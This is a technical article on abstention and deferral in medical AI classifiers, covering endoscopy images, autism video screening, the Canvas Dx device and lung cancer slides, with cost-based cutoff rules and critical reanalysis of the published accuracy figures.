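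Plotting the two kinds of error separately avoids having to agree on how to weigh them against each other. *Not Just How Much, But Where* compares ten ways of deciding which cases to defer, plotting one curve for the rate of missed critical cases and another for all errors. The area under the first curve ranged from 0.285 for the best method, which measures uncertainty about the critical classes specifically, to 0.650 for the worst. The best method's overall error rate stayed competitive, so prioritizing the critical classes did not add many errors elsewhere.

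Risk–coverage curves also leave out errors made after deferral. Konuk and colleagues point out that risk tends to keep falling as coverage drops to zero, which makes a model that never answers look best. They instead plot the sum of the doctors' errors on deferred cases and the model's errors on retained ones. This total equals the doctors' error rate at zero coverage and the model's at full coverage, and it can be lower than both in between. It was lower in their ovarian data, so deferring more cases past a certain point made the results worse. The best coverage on familiar hospitals ranged from about 60% to 95%, depending on the uncertainty method. For images from ultrasound machines absent from the training data, combining doctors and model improved the F1 score, an average of sensitivity and PPV, by about 4% over either alone, while requiring 75% less of the doctors' time. These results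 come from simulations that paired stored model outputs with stored readings, and doctors might read differently if they knew a case was deferred because the model was unsure.

A joint error rate, like any other accuracy figure, can improve even as more diseased patients are missed. With the 90% reviewer, score Y produces 93 errors in 1,000 patients, compared with 155 for the model alone and 100 for the reviewer alone, but the combination misses more diseased patients than either. The F1 score partly corrects for this. It is 0.63 for the combination, 0.64 for the reviewer and 0.51 for the model.

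### Endoscopy images at unfamiliar resolutions

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* gives a full-size example, with enough detail to reconstruct the four counts. The task was to distinguish images of the digestive tract that showed abnormalities, such as polyps and inflammation, from normal ones. The researchers trained five networks on 837 images that shared one resolution and tested the ensemble on 5,909 images at other resolutions. The ensemble performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.723. The AUROC was 0.994 when they split the same collection at random, although the random split also allowed far more training images.

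They then ranked the test images by entropy and kept the most certain quarter. Accuracy rose from about 0.68 to 0.852, specificity from 0.845 to 0.985 and sensitivity from 0.461 to 0.611. The researchers attribute the accuracy gain mainly to specificity and say that the deferred 75%, which held most of the abnormal images, must go to an expert. They set this cutoff on the test images, so a threshold fixed in advance could have kept a very different share.

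The share of all abnormal images that the model still catches can be calculated from the headline results, which don't report it directly. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, so prevalence equals (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity). Prevalence among the 1,477 retained images is therefore (0.985 − 0.852) / (0.985 − 0.611), or 35.6%, which is about 525 abnormal images. At a sensitivity of 0.611, the model finds about 321 of them.

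For the whole test set, the paper reports two pairs of results, a sensitivity of 0.461 with a specificity of 0.845 and a sensitivity of 0.417 with a specificity of 0.874. Both pairs imply about 2,465 abnormal images. This is consistent with the paper's list of findings, in which the nine larger groups of abnormal test images total 2,426 and the small groups it omits could add at most 45. The model with abstention therefore detects about 321 of 2,465 abnormal images, or 13%. Without abstention it detects 46%, or 42% by the second pair of results.

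| Estimated counts | All 5,909 images | Retained 1,477 images | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,136 | 321 | 28% |
| False negatives | 1,329 | 204 | 15% |
| False positives | 534 | 14 | 3% |
| True negatives | 2,910 | 938 | 32% |

The retention rule explains the uneven gains. The model kept true negatives at about twelve times the rate of false positives, so specificity rose sharply. It kept true positives at less than twice the rate of false negatives, so sensitivity rose only modestly. PPV rose from about 68% to 96% and NPV from about 69% to 82%. Prevalence among the retained cases fell from 42% to 36%, which raised NPV a little and limited the gain in PPV.

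Of the roughly 1,142 retained images that the model called normal, about 204, or nearly one in five, were abnormal. These counts only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases". The model's positive calls were more reliable, with around 14 false positives in 335.

The errors may include polyps and oesophagitis, although the paper describes the model as detecting both reliably. These two groups contain about 1,550 test images, but the model found only about 1,140 abnormal images of any kind, so it must have missed at least 400 images from these groups. Both groups had low average entropy, so the missed images are likely to pass the threshold.

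An expert who reads only the images the model defers cannot correct the model's misses among the images it keeps. If a reviewer with 90% sensitivity read the 4,432 deferred images, the reviewer and model together would find about 84% of all abnormal images. The same reviewer would find 90% by reading all 5,909 images.

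## Autism videos: searching for two cutoffs under a limit on abstention

Families in the United States often wait more than a year for a specialist autism assessment, which can involve up to eight hours of testing. A model that classified the clear cases and referred the rest to specialists could shorten that wait. Roberts (2019) examined this idea for a toddler screening tool in *Beyond Pass Fail*, and Canvas Dx, an authorised device, gives a result only when its score falls outside the range between two cutoffs. In *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, a paper for the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026, Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025) used short videos of children to search for the best pair of cutoffs.

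Their dataset covers 1,031 children, 588 with an autism diagnosis and 443 without. Of the 443, 38% had another developmental condition. The videos came from parents' phones, clinics, a mobile game and YouTube, and 106 raters, about half of them clinicians, scored 30 behaviours on a four-point scale. The researchers wanted noisy data to test abstention under difficult conditions. The dataset may still be too easy, because they kept children from the parent and YouTube videos only if a clinician who didn't know the reported diagnosis watched the video and reached the same conclusion. That probably removed some of the ambiguous children for whom abstention is meant.

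The models were four logistic regressions that the team had trained earlier on records of clinical assessments. A logistic regression adds up weighted ratings to get a total z and converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Ko and colleagues mostly analysed LR6, which uses six behaviours, because its sensitivity and specificity were the closest to equal. LR9 was more accurate overall (71.9% against 68.6%), but its specificity was only 58.0%.

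### A window around one cutoff

Without abstention, LR6 classifies a child as positive when p is above 0.5. Ko and colleagues replaced that threshold with a lower cutoff tL and an upper cutoff tU. The model gives a negative result when p < tL, gives a positive result when p > tU, and abstains otherwise.

A window between two cutoffs is still an ordinary uncertainty threshold. Let m be the midpoint of the window and w half its width. The model abstains exactly when |p − m| ≤ w, so closeness to m is the uncertainty score and w sets the threshold. A window from 0.30 to 0.75 has m = 0.525 and w = 0.225. With a percentile threshold on one minus the highest probability, m is always 0.5, but the search can move it.

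In *Vignette Uncertain Interval*, Landsheer (2020) explains that a medical test is least informative around the value that is equally common in people with and without the disease. A patient near that value has close to an even chance of a wrong result, and a second measurement could easily reverse the first. A score based on distance from a cutoff captures this doubt but misses disagreement between raters, because LR6 uses only the median of all the ratings for a child.

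Landsheer's example, a blood test for prostate cancer (PSA), also shows that a window of uncertain results can lower specificity or sensitivity. At the usual cutoff of 4 micrograms per litre, sensitivity was 56%. Treating results from 1.92 to 4.00 as uncertain raised sensitivity to 76% but lowered specificity slightly, to 89%. Everyone in that window would otherwise have tested negative, so the window removed 60 missed cancers and 100 correct negatives but no false positives. Sensitivity began to fall too in one of the wider windows, and Landsheer concludes that widening "should therefore not be applied blindly".

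### The grid search

To choose tL and tU, Ko and colleagues took 2,000 evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest probabilities that LR6 gave and tested every pair, about two million. For each pair, they calculated the abstention rate and the four usual metrics. They then capped the abstention rate and looked for the pair with the highest Youden's J within that limit.

Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, had formalised this twenty years earlier as the bounded-abstention model, using misclassification cost per classified case instead of J. A limit on abstention makes sense when reviewers are scarce. If 100 children are referred each month and specialists can see 30, the model can abstain on at most 30%. Pietraszek also described the reverse problem, in which a team sets the performance it needs and finds the lowest abstention rate that achieves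 it.

The table shows the search results for LR6. The paper gives the cutoffs, sensitivity, specificity and J. PPV and NPV at each ceiling are calculated from counts of children reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Abstention ceiling | tL to tU | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0.5 only | 66.5% | 71.3% | 0.378 | 75.5% | 61.6% |
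| 10% | 0.403–0.548 | 71.4% | 72.3% | 0.437 | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| 20% | 0.369–0.692 | 69.9% | 78.3% | 0.482 | 80.6% | 66.8% |
| 30% | 0.297–0.753 | 74.5% | 78.8% | 0.532 | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 0.194–0.706 | 85.9% | 70.5% | 0.564 | 81.0% | 77.3% |
| 50% | 0.165–0.846 | 86.4% | 74.9% | 0.613 | 82.8% | 79.7% |

The best J rises each time the ceiling on abstention is raised. It could not have fallen, because every pair of cutoffs that satisfies a 30% ceiling also satisfies a 40% ceiling. The size of the gains and the changes in the separate metrics are therefore more informative than the rise itself.

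Ko and colleagues single out the 30% ceiling as a promising compromise, with sensitivity up 8 points and specificity up 7. At the 40% ceiling, specificity is 70.5%, below the 71.3% that LR6 reaches without abstaining, so they are wrong to write that both measures improve on the baseline at every ceiling.

Specificity drops at the 40% ceiling because the model keeps a larger share of its false positives (74 of 127, or 58%) than of its true negatives (177 of 316, or 56%). Sensitivity rises by 19 points because, among children with autism, the model keeps 81% of those it had identified and only 26% of those it had missed. The change in J is the sum of these two changes, so J improves by a large amount. The drop in specificity is tiny, since three more correct calls among the 251 children without autism it kept would have erased it, but nothing in the search prevents a bigger one.

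A team can rule this out by adding a condition. In another set of searches, Ko and colleagues held one metric at or above its baseline and maximised the other. (The table's row labels appear to swap the two metrics, because the rows labelled as fixing sensitivity show specificity staying near 71.4% while sensitivity climbs.) When specificity is held at or above its baseline, the best sensitivity under a 40% ceiling on abstention is 82.5%. The condition lowers the best sensitivity by about 3 points.

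### Two claims that the table rules out

The paper states that reaching about 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity takes an abstention rate of roughly 20 to 30%. That requires a J of 0.80 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. The best J from any pair of cutoffs is 0.532 under the 30% ceiling and 0.564 under the 40% ceiling, so LR6 would have to abstain on more than 40% of children to reach 80% on both metrics. At 30% abstention, sensitivity and specificity cannot both exceed 76.6%, which is low even for a loose reading of "about 80%". The best J under the 50% ceiling is 0.613, which is high enough for 80% on both but does not show that any pair of cutoffs achieves it.

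A claim about predictive values has the same problem. Ko and colleagues write that the model can reach an NPV of 95% and a PPV of 75% while abstaining on less than 20% of children, which would make it useful for triage. But in the 50% row, 41 of the 202 children whom LR6 clears have autism. For an NPV of 95%, tL would have to be lower still, and the model could clear at most 169 children. To keep abstention under 20%, it would then have to call at least 656 of the others positive, and the counts imply that at most about 74% of those calls would be right. Even reaching 74% would require a lower cutoff at which the model no longer clears 33 of the 41 children with autism but still clears all 161 without it, which is very unlikely.

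The 80% question is an example of Pietraszek's reverse problem, and statisticians have methods for it. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) minimise abstention subject to separate limits on missed cases and false alarms. They note that Hanczar and Dougherty (2008) had already optimised two cutoffs on a fixed score this way, but without guarantees for new data. Kalan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each error rate exceeds its limit by at most a margin roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people in that class. Their error rates are also harder to make look good, because they divide by everyone in the class. At the 40% ceiling, LR6 wrongly clears 52 children with autism, which is 14% of the 368 it classifies and 9% of all 588.

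### Choosing and scoring on the same children

Ko and colleagues chose each pair of cutoffs and measured its performance on the same 1,031 children, so the search favoured pairs that did well partly by chance. They acknowledge that this "could introduce optimistic bias" and recommend a separate evaluation dataset or nested cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses settings on one part of the data and scores them on another.

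Two features of the study limit overfitting. The team had trained LR6 on entirely different data, so only the two cutoffs could be fitted to these children. Searching two million pairs also gives less opportunity to overfit than two million independent attempts would, because 1,031 children have at most 1,031 different probabilities and neighbouring pairs classify nearly everyone alike. Chance could still have a sizeable effect, however. If the 368 and 251 retained children are treated as random samples, J at the 40% ceiling has a standard error of about 0.034, slightly more than the difference in J between the 30% and 40% rows.

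Other studies suggest an overstatement of a few points at this sample size. In the depression-questionnaire simulations by Levis and colleagues, searching for one cutoff using data from 1,000 people inflated sensitivity by 1.8 points and picked the population's true best cutoff only 33% of the time. Fixing the cutoff beforehand eliminated the inflation. *CARE-X* (2026), a study of a model that reads chest X-rays, chose its cutoffs and scored them on the same 1,047 images. Repeating the analysis with separate images for the two steps changed sensitivity and specificity by at most 3.8 points, and often by less than one. Both studies searched for a single cutoff for each test or condition, so searching for a pair could overstate performance somewhat more.

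*Precision-Optimised Post-Stroke Prognoses* (Hope, Bowman and colleagues, 2025) is closer in design because it also tuned two cutoffs. It used brain scans and basic patient details from 1,367 stroke patients to predict whether each of eight language skills would be in the normal range. The model produces a score for "normal" and a score for "impaired", and predicts a class only when that class's score passes its cutoff. The researchers tuned the cutoffs for high PPV and NPV, with "normal" as the positive result.

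PPV and NPV were generally lower in the validation patients than in the training patients. The drop was noticeable among the highest values, with PPVs above 95% in training often falling in validation. In a third group of patients, not used for training or tuning, average PPV ranged from 83.2% for repeating words to 97.3% for fluency and exceeded 90% for six of the eight skills. NPV ranged from 87.8% to 94.9%. Performance therefore fell somewhat short of the targets but mostly held up. Some of the drop probably occurred because the model, a flexible ensemble of decision trees, fits its training patients closely. LR6 would not have that problem with these children.

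High precision also left most stroke patients without a prediction. For understanding speech, there were about a quarter as many confident "normal" predictions as patients with normal scores, and 6% as many confident "impaired" predictions as impaired patients.

Given these results, optimism probably doesn't explain the whole rise in J from 0.378 to 0.564 in the autism study, but the individual cutoffs are doubtful. A hospital that adopted 0.1944 and 0.7060 should expect somewhat lower performance than the table shows, and a new sample of children would probably produce a different pair.

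### Chow's rule with unequal costs

The grid search needs a limit on abstention and a measure to maximise. J is a questionable measure here because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally. More of the children have autism than not, so missing one child with autism lowers J by less than one false alarm does, and few clinicians would choose that weighting.

Chow's rule starts from the consequences instead. Let cN be the cost of a missed case, cP the cost of a false alarm and r the cost of a review, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. For a child with probability p of autism, the three options have these expected costs:

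- A negative call costs p × cN.
- A positive call costs (1 − p) × cP.
- A review costs r.

Expected loss is lowest with a negative call when p is below r/cN, a positive call when p is above 1 − r/cP, and review in between. Chow's original rule assumed equal losses for the two kinds of error. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general version, in which the two cutoffs move independently.

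Suppose a review has a loss of 1, a missed case 20 and a false alarm 4. The lower cutoff is then 1/20 = 0.05 and the upper is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For a child with p = 0.40, the expected loss is 8 if the model calls the child negative, 2.4 if it calls the child positive and 1 if the child is reviewed, so the model should abstain.

Closeness to 0.5 would be the wrong uncertainty score here because the two types of error are not equally harmful. The limit on the risk of error is 5% for negative calls and 25% for positive ones. A child at p = 0.10 goes to review because a negative call would have a 10% risk of being wrong. A child at p = 0.80 is closer to 0.5 but does not go to review, since the 20% risk of a wrong positive call is within the limit. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, write the rule in terms of this error risk, with a separate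 limit for each type of call.

The window depends heavily on the costs:

| Review (r) | Missed case (cN) | False alarm (cP) | Review when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 0.05 and 0.75 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.10 and 0.50 |
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 0.02 and 0.75 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.05 and 0.50 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | never |

In the last row, r is too high for review to be worthwhile for anyone. Pietraszek shows that review is worthwhile only if r is at most cN × cP / (cN + cP), which is 3.33 for these error costs. If r is higher, the model should use a single cutoff of cP / (cN + cP), or 0.167.

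Imperfect reviewers also narrow the window. Yu and colleagues add the expected loss from reviewers' mistakes to r. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, both for children with autism and for those without it, the window in the first row narrows from 0.05–0.75 to about 0.08–0.46. Many children who should be referred to a perfect reviewer are then better off with the model's positive call.

### What the rule would need from LR6

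Chow's rule needs probabilities accurate enough to put p on the correct side of each cutoff. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a patient above the upper cutoff gets the same call whether the value is 0.88 or 0.96. But in some ranges, LR6's probabilities aren't even that accurate. In the reconstructed counts, 121 children fall between 0.194 and 0.297, and 53 of them (44%) have autism. Among children below 0.165, 20% have autism. Ko and colleagues used the model without calibrating it and say that any clinical use would require calibration.

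A team that used 0.05 and 0.75 directly as cutoffs for LR6 would therefore not get the trade-off it intended. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate cutoffs for each class. The grid search has the advantage of using only the order in which the model ranks the children, so calibration that preserves this order would leave its results essentially unchanged.

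A team can combine the two approaches by searching over pairs of cutoffs for the lowest total cost. With the invented costs of 1, 20 and 4 and a perfect reviewer, the children in the study give these totals:

| Policy | Missed | False alarms | Reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 197 | 127 | 0 | 4,448 |
| Best J, 30% ceiling | 105 | 66 | 309 | 2,673 |
| Best J, 50% ceiling | 41 | 54 | 515 | 1,551 |
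| Review every child | 0 | 0 | 1,031 | 1,031 |
| Positive calls above 0.753, review the rest | 0 | 66 | 659 | 923 |

At these costs, every window that maximises J is worse than sending all the children to a specialist. LR6 is useful for confirming likely autism but too unreliable to rule it out for any child in this group. Where autism is less common than the 57% in this dataset, LR6's negative calls would be right more often and its positive calls less often.

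### Disagreement about costs

The calculation is reliable only if the numbers 1, 20 and 4 are right, and it is hard to see who could settle them. A missed case may mean years without early support. A false alarm may cause distress and lead to therapy the child does not need. A review takes specialist time and lengthens the wait for the other families in the queue, so its cost rises as the model abstains more. These burdens fall on different people and have no common unit. Hu notes that the application may determine the costs of errors, but that the cost of rejecting a case is generally unknown. In Pietraszek's simulations, that cost strongly affected how many cases went unclassified.

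Patients also differ in which predictions they want to hear. Hope and colleagues suggest that some people recovering from a stroke would want to hear a hopeful prediction even at modest confidence, but would not want to hear a bad one however certain it was. They leave clinicians to judge the balance, and argue that accurate confidence estimates may matter more than high ones because each patient could then set their own threshold.

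A ceiling on abstention, or a limit on how many children of each class the model may defer, as in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), lets a team choose cutoffs without agreeing on how much worse one error is than the other. The cutoffs still imply a preference between the errors. If LR6's outputs were true probabilities, the cutoffs at the 30% ceiling would be optimal for a team that considered a false alarm about 20% worse than a missed case. Those at the 40% ceiling would suit a team that considered a missed case about 50% worse than a false alarm. Nobody in the study chose either preference, and the reversal happened because the higher ceiling allowed another hundred children to be deferred.

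## Canvas Dx: an authorised autism device that can return no result

Ko and colleagues capped how often their model could abstain and then looked for the best accuracy within that limit. Cognoa, the company behind Canvas Dx, instead fixed minimum predictive values and accepted whatever abstention rate resulted. Canvas Dx is an autism diagnosis aid that clinicians in the United States can prescribe. In its main trial, about two children in three got no result.

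### Three inputs and two cutoffs

Canvas Dx is software for children aged 18 to 72 months whose caregiver or clinician is worried about their development. It combines answers to 64 questions from three sources. A caregiver fills in a phone questionnaire in about five minutes and uploads two short home videos, which trained analysts score. The child's clinician answers more questions in about ten minutes. A machine-learning model made of many small decision trees turns the answers into a score between 1 and 6.

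According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, the device then compares the score with two preset cutoffs. A score above the upper cutoff gives "Positive for ASD" (autism spectrum disorder), and a score below the lower one gives "Negative for ASD". If the information does not support a reliable answer, the device returns "No Result", which Cognoa now calls "Indeterminate".

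*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) explains how Cognoa chose the cutoffs. The company agreed with the FDA that PPV had to exceed 65% and NPV 85%. It then tried pairs of cutoffs that met both minimums on its development data but had different abstention rates, and used cross-validation to choose one. One of the trial's primary objectives was to measure the share of children who got no result, but the trial set no limit on that share. Cognoa had tested an earlier version with a limit. *Multi-modular AI Approach to Streamline Autism Diagnosis in Young Children* (2020) reports sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 75% when the model had to classify every child, and 90% and 83% when it could leave up to 30% of children inconclusive.

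### What the FDA authorised

The FDA granted the De Novo request for Canvas Dx on 2 June 2021. It describes De Novo classification as a pathway for new types of device with low to moderate risk. It put Canvas Dx in class II, which means the device must meet special controls. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI device shortens autism diagnosis time* calls the device "FDA-approved", a common mistake, since premarket approval is the route for class III devices.

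The classification order in the Federal Register (2022) also created a legal category, the pediatric autism spectrum disorder diagnosis aid. Another company can now use the less demanding 510(k) process by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Devices in the category are available only on prescription, and their labels must state that they are not stand-alone diagnostics.

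### The pivotal trial

The trial enrolled 711 children at 14 sites in six states between August 2019 and June 2020. Families and clinicians completed all the device's inputs for 585 children, and 425 of these also had a specialist evaluation. The pandemic closed nine sites and caused many of the missing evaluations. Accuracy is known only for the 425, because the others have no reference diagnosis.

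For that diagnosis, a specialist examined each child against the criteria in DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual. A second specialist, who did not know the first's conclusion, reviewed the medical history and a video of the examination. If they disagreed, a third specialist reviewed the case and the majority decided. The first two disagreed on 21% of the children, so even the reference standard involved a good deal of judgement. Of the children, 122 (29%) had autism, 263 had another developmental or behavioural condition, and 40 had neither.

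The device gave a positive or negative result to 135 of the 425 children (31.8%). The table compares its accuracy for those 135 with its accuracy for all 425 when every missing result counts as a failure. Counts are in brackets, with 95% confidence intervals where Megerian and colleagues calculated them.

| | 135 children with a result | All 425, no result counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.4% (63 of 64; 91.6–100%) | 51.6% (63 of 122; 42.4–60.8%) |
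| Specificity | 78.9% (56 of 71; 67.6–87.7%) | 18.5% (56 of 303; 14.3–23.3%) |
| PPV | 80.8% (63 of 78; 70.3–88.8%) | 20.3% (63 of 310) |
| NPV | 98.3% (56 of 57; 90.6–100%) | 48.7% (56 of 115) |

Megerian and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity would fall to 51.6% and 18.5% if the option of no result were removed. That is a mistake, because a device that had to answer would classify some of the 290 unresolved children correctly. If all 290 scored between the two cutoffs, calling them all negative would leave sensitivity at 51.6% but raise specificity to 95.0%, while calling them all positive would leave specificity at 18.5% but raise sensitivity to 99.2%. No single cutoff could produce both low figures. The right-hand column instead measures how often the device gave a correct result, which it did for about half the children with autism and fewer than a fifth of those without.

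### More results in routine use

The trial left room for looser cutoffs, because even the lower end of the confidence interval for NPV, 90.6%, was well above the required 85%. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that optimising the cutoffs in 2023 let the device return more results without changing its accuracy.

The FDA (2025) has since cleared a change control plan for the device through the 510(k) process. Under the plan, Cognoa can use new data to adjust the previously frozen cutoffs, retrain the model or add questions without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. The company submitted no new clinical testing with the plan, but each change must pass a performance evaluation. The stated aim of adjusting the cutoffs is to give more children a result while PPV and NPV hold steady or improve.

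After the device was authorised, Cognoa checked how it had performed in the first 254 completed prescriptions, which came from 100 prescribers in 20 states. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports on its performance in 28 consecutive children at a specialist clinic of Children's National Hospital in Washington, DC.

| | Trial | First 254 prescriptions | Children's National |
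|---|---|---|---|
| Children with autism | 29% | 55% | 68% |
| Received a result | 32% | 63% | 79% |
| Sensitivity | 98.4% | 99.1% | 94.1% |
| Specificity | 78.9% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| PPV | 80.8% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| NPV | 98.3% | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity, no result as failure | 51.6% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| Specificity, no result as failure | 18.5% | 34.8% | 44.4% |

Between the trial and the first 254 prescriptions, coverage doubled and none of the four metrics got appreciably worse. The children were different too, so better cutoffs may not explain the improvement. In the trial, 52% of children with autism got a result, as did 23% of the others. At those rates, 39% of the children in the 254 prescriptions would have got a result, so the higher share with autism explains about a quarter of the increase. The rest could come from looser cutoffs, or from children whose autism was easier to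 recognise or rule out. It is unclear which cutoffs were used for these children, since the FDA's 2025 summary describes Canvas Dx as identical to the device it authorised in 2021.

PPV rose to 92.4% in routine use, but hardly any of the rise reflects a more accurate device. Of the 160 children who got a result in routine use, 69% had autism, compared with 47% in the trial. In a group with that higher proportion, the trial's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 91%.

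The reference diagnoses were also weaker than in the trial. For the 254 prescriptions, blinded specialists judged the same videos and questionnaires that the device used, without examining the child. A video that missed a child's difficulties could therefore lead the device and the specialists to the same wrong conclusion. At Children's National, developmental paediatricians did examine the children, but only five children without autism received a result, so the confidence interval for specificity runs from 38% to 96%.

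A third group comes from Missouri, where *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (2025) tested Canvas Dx with primary care clinicians in the ECHO Autism training programme. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 52% of 80 children got a result and that none was wrong. With only about 42 results, the true error rate could still be as high as 8%.

Cognoa also tried other cutoffs on the 254 prescriptions, which gives an idea of what each extra result costs:

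| | Cutoffs in use | Looser cutoffs | Extra results |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 110 | 120 | 10 |
| False positives | 9 | 22 | 13 |
| True negatives | 40 | 59 | 19 |
| False negatives | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Children with a result | 160 | 205 | 45 |

Of the 45 extra results, 16 were wrong, compared with 10 of the original 160. Most of these errors came from moving the upper cutoff, which added 23 positive results, 13 of them false. Moving the lower cutoff added 22 negative results, of which 3 were wrong. A team that wanted higher coverage would probably do better to move the lower cutoff first, provided it could accept the three additional missed diagnoses. Cutoffs strict enough to remove every error gave a result to only about a fifth of the children. Cognoa chose and scored all these alternatives on the same 254 children, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

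### Rules for reporting inconclusive results

The special controls in the Federal Register require clinical testing that measures sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV against a reference diagnosis. The label must explain each output and how the company determined the cutoffs. The controls do not cap the share of children who get no result or specify whether those children should be included in the denominators of those measures.

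The FDA's 2007 general guidance on the statistics of diagnostic tests goes further and treats dropping equivocal results from performance calculations as poor practice. Journals rely on reporting checklists. STARD, the usual checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, covers how authors handled indeterminate results, and STARD-AI extends it to studies of AI. TRIPOD+AI, the checklist for prediction models, covers what a model outputs and how its developers chose any classification cutoffs. These checklists govern disclosure, so an author who explains the method can still lead with the figures from either column of the trial table.

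Megerian and colleagues did well by this standard. They published the counts for all three outputs, and their abstract gives both versions of sensitivity and specificity. Shorter accounts by others are less clear. The FDA's press release says the device was right about 98.4% of the patients who had autism. That figure covers only the 64 children with autism who got a result. The device identified 63 of the 122 children with autism in the trial. *Compact subsets of autism screening items* also quotes the 98% sensitivity without giving the share of children it is based on.

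### Whether two in three is too many

The argument for frequent abstention is that a wrong answer can do harm. The Federal Register lists delayed diagnosis and treatment as the risk of a false negative, and inappropriate treatment and a possible delay in finding the child's real condition as the risks of a false positive. A child without a result has lost little beyond the time spent on questionnaires and videos, and can still see a specialist. Megerian and colleagues argue that cutting specialist referrals by even a third could shorten waits considerably. But the device could have cut referrals by at most a third in their trial, and only if no child with a result needed further assessment, which is unrealistic because the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

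The current report sorts children who get no result into low, moderate and high bands. Resnik and colleagues note that in a separate development dataset, 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in these bands, respectively, had autism. A clinic could use the bands to decide whom to see first, although a 5% chance of autism may not reassure a worried family.

The main objection is that families who get no result return to the queue the device was meant to shorten. At Children's National, the wait for an autism evaluation was more than 12 months. In its press release, the FDA lists the absence of a result, alongside false positives and false negatives, as a cause of misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis. In the trial, the device returned no result for 58 of the 122 children with autism and a false negative for only one. Counting only the false negative as a failure would leave out the 58 children who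 got no result.

Another objection is that the device may mainly resolve cases that were already clear. Megerian and colleagues point out that 91% of the children without a result had at least one neurodevelopmental disorder, but this is little evidence that the device abstained on the complicated cases, because 90% of the children with a result had one too. The severity ratings are stronger evidence. Among children with autism whose social communication needed "very substantial support", the highest of three levels, the device identified 44 of 65, compared with 19 of 56 at the two lower levels. The specialists' confidence is weak evidence in the same direction. They were completely certain of the diagnosis for 71% of the autistic children the device identified and 64% of those it left unresolved, a gap that chance could easily explain.

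Speeding up diagnosis for the most severely affected children is valuable because they may have the most to gain from early support. But if the device takes the clearer cases out of the queue, the specialists' remaining evaluations will on average be harder and may take longer, in which case a third fewer referrals would save less than a third of their time.

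## Lung cancer slides: a threshold fixed in training and tested at other hospitals

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) fixed every cutoff within their training data, then applied the cutoffs unchanged to patients from other hospitals. Ko and colleagues, by contrast, chose and scored their autism cutoffs on the same children.

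The model classifies microscope slides of lung tumours as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer. Treatment depends on the type. When a tumour looks ambiguous under the standard stain, guidelines recommend adding two antibody stains, so laboratories already have a way to handle the slides the model defers.

Dolezal and colleagues criticise several earlier pathology studies for choosing uncertainty thresholds by hand after seeing the uncertainty scores of the patients they reported on. Ianni, Soans and colleagues (2019) had already avoided this in *Augmenting the Pathology Lab*, which describes a system that sorts skin biopsies into four classes. They fixed three confidence cutoffs that gave 90%, 95% and 98% accuracy on one laboratory's validation slides, then tested them at three other laboratories. Accuracy there was 83%, 94% and 98%,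 with coverage of 83%, 46% and 20%. The strictest cutoff met its target but left four in five specimens to a pathologist. The team had also fine-tuned the model on about 520 slides from each new laboratory, so only the cutoffs were carried over unchanged.

### From tiles to a patient

A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process whole, so Dolezal and colleagues cut each one into square tiles 302 micrometres wide, typically about 1,000 per slide. They trained the network on 941 slides, one per patient, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection. Nearly equal numbers of these slides showed adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The network processes each tile 30 times with dropout switched on. The mean of the 30 outputs is the tile's prediction, from 0 for adenocarcinoma to 1 for squamous, and their standard deviation is the tile's uncertainty.

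The model then abstains at two levels. It first discards every tile whose uncertainty is at or above a tile cutoff. It then averages the predictions and uncertainties of the remaining tiles to get the slide's prediction and uncertainty. If the slide's uncertainty is at or above a second cutoff, the model gives no answer for the slide. When a patient has several slides, the researchers pool all the tiles. Dolezal's *Lung Adeno/Squam v1 Model Card* lists the cutoffs for the model trained on all 941 slides as 0.0228 for tiles and 0.0139 for slides.

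An invented slide with five tiles shows the effect:

| Tile | Mean of 30 outputs | Standard deviation | Below 0.0228? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.016 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.060 | No |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.045 | No |

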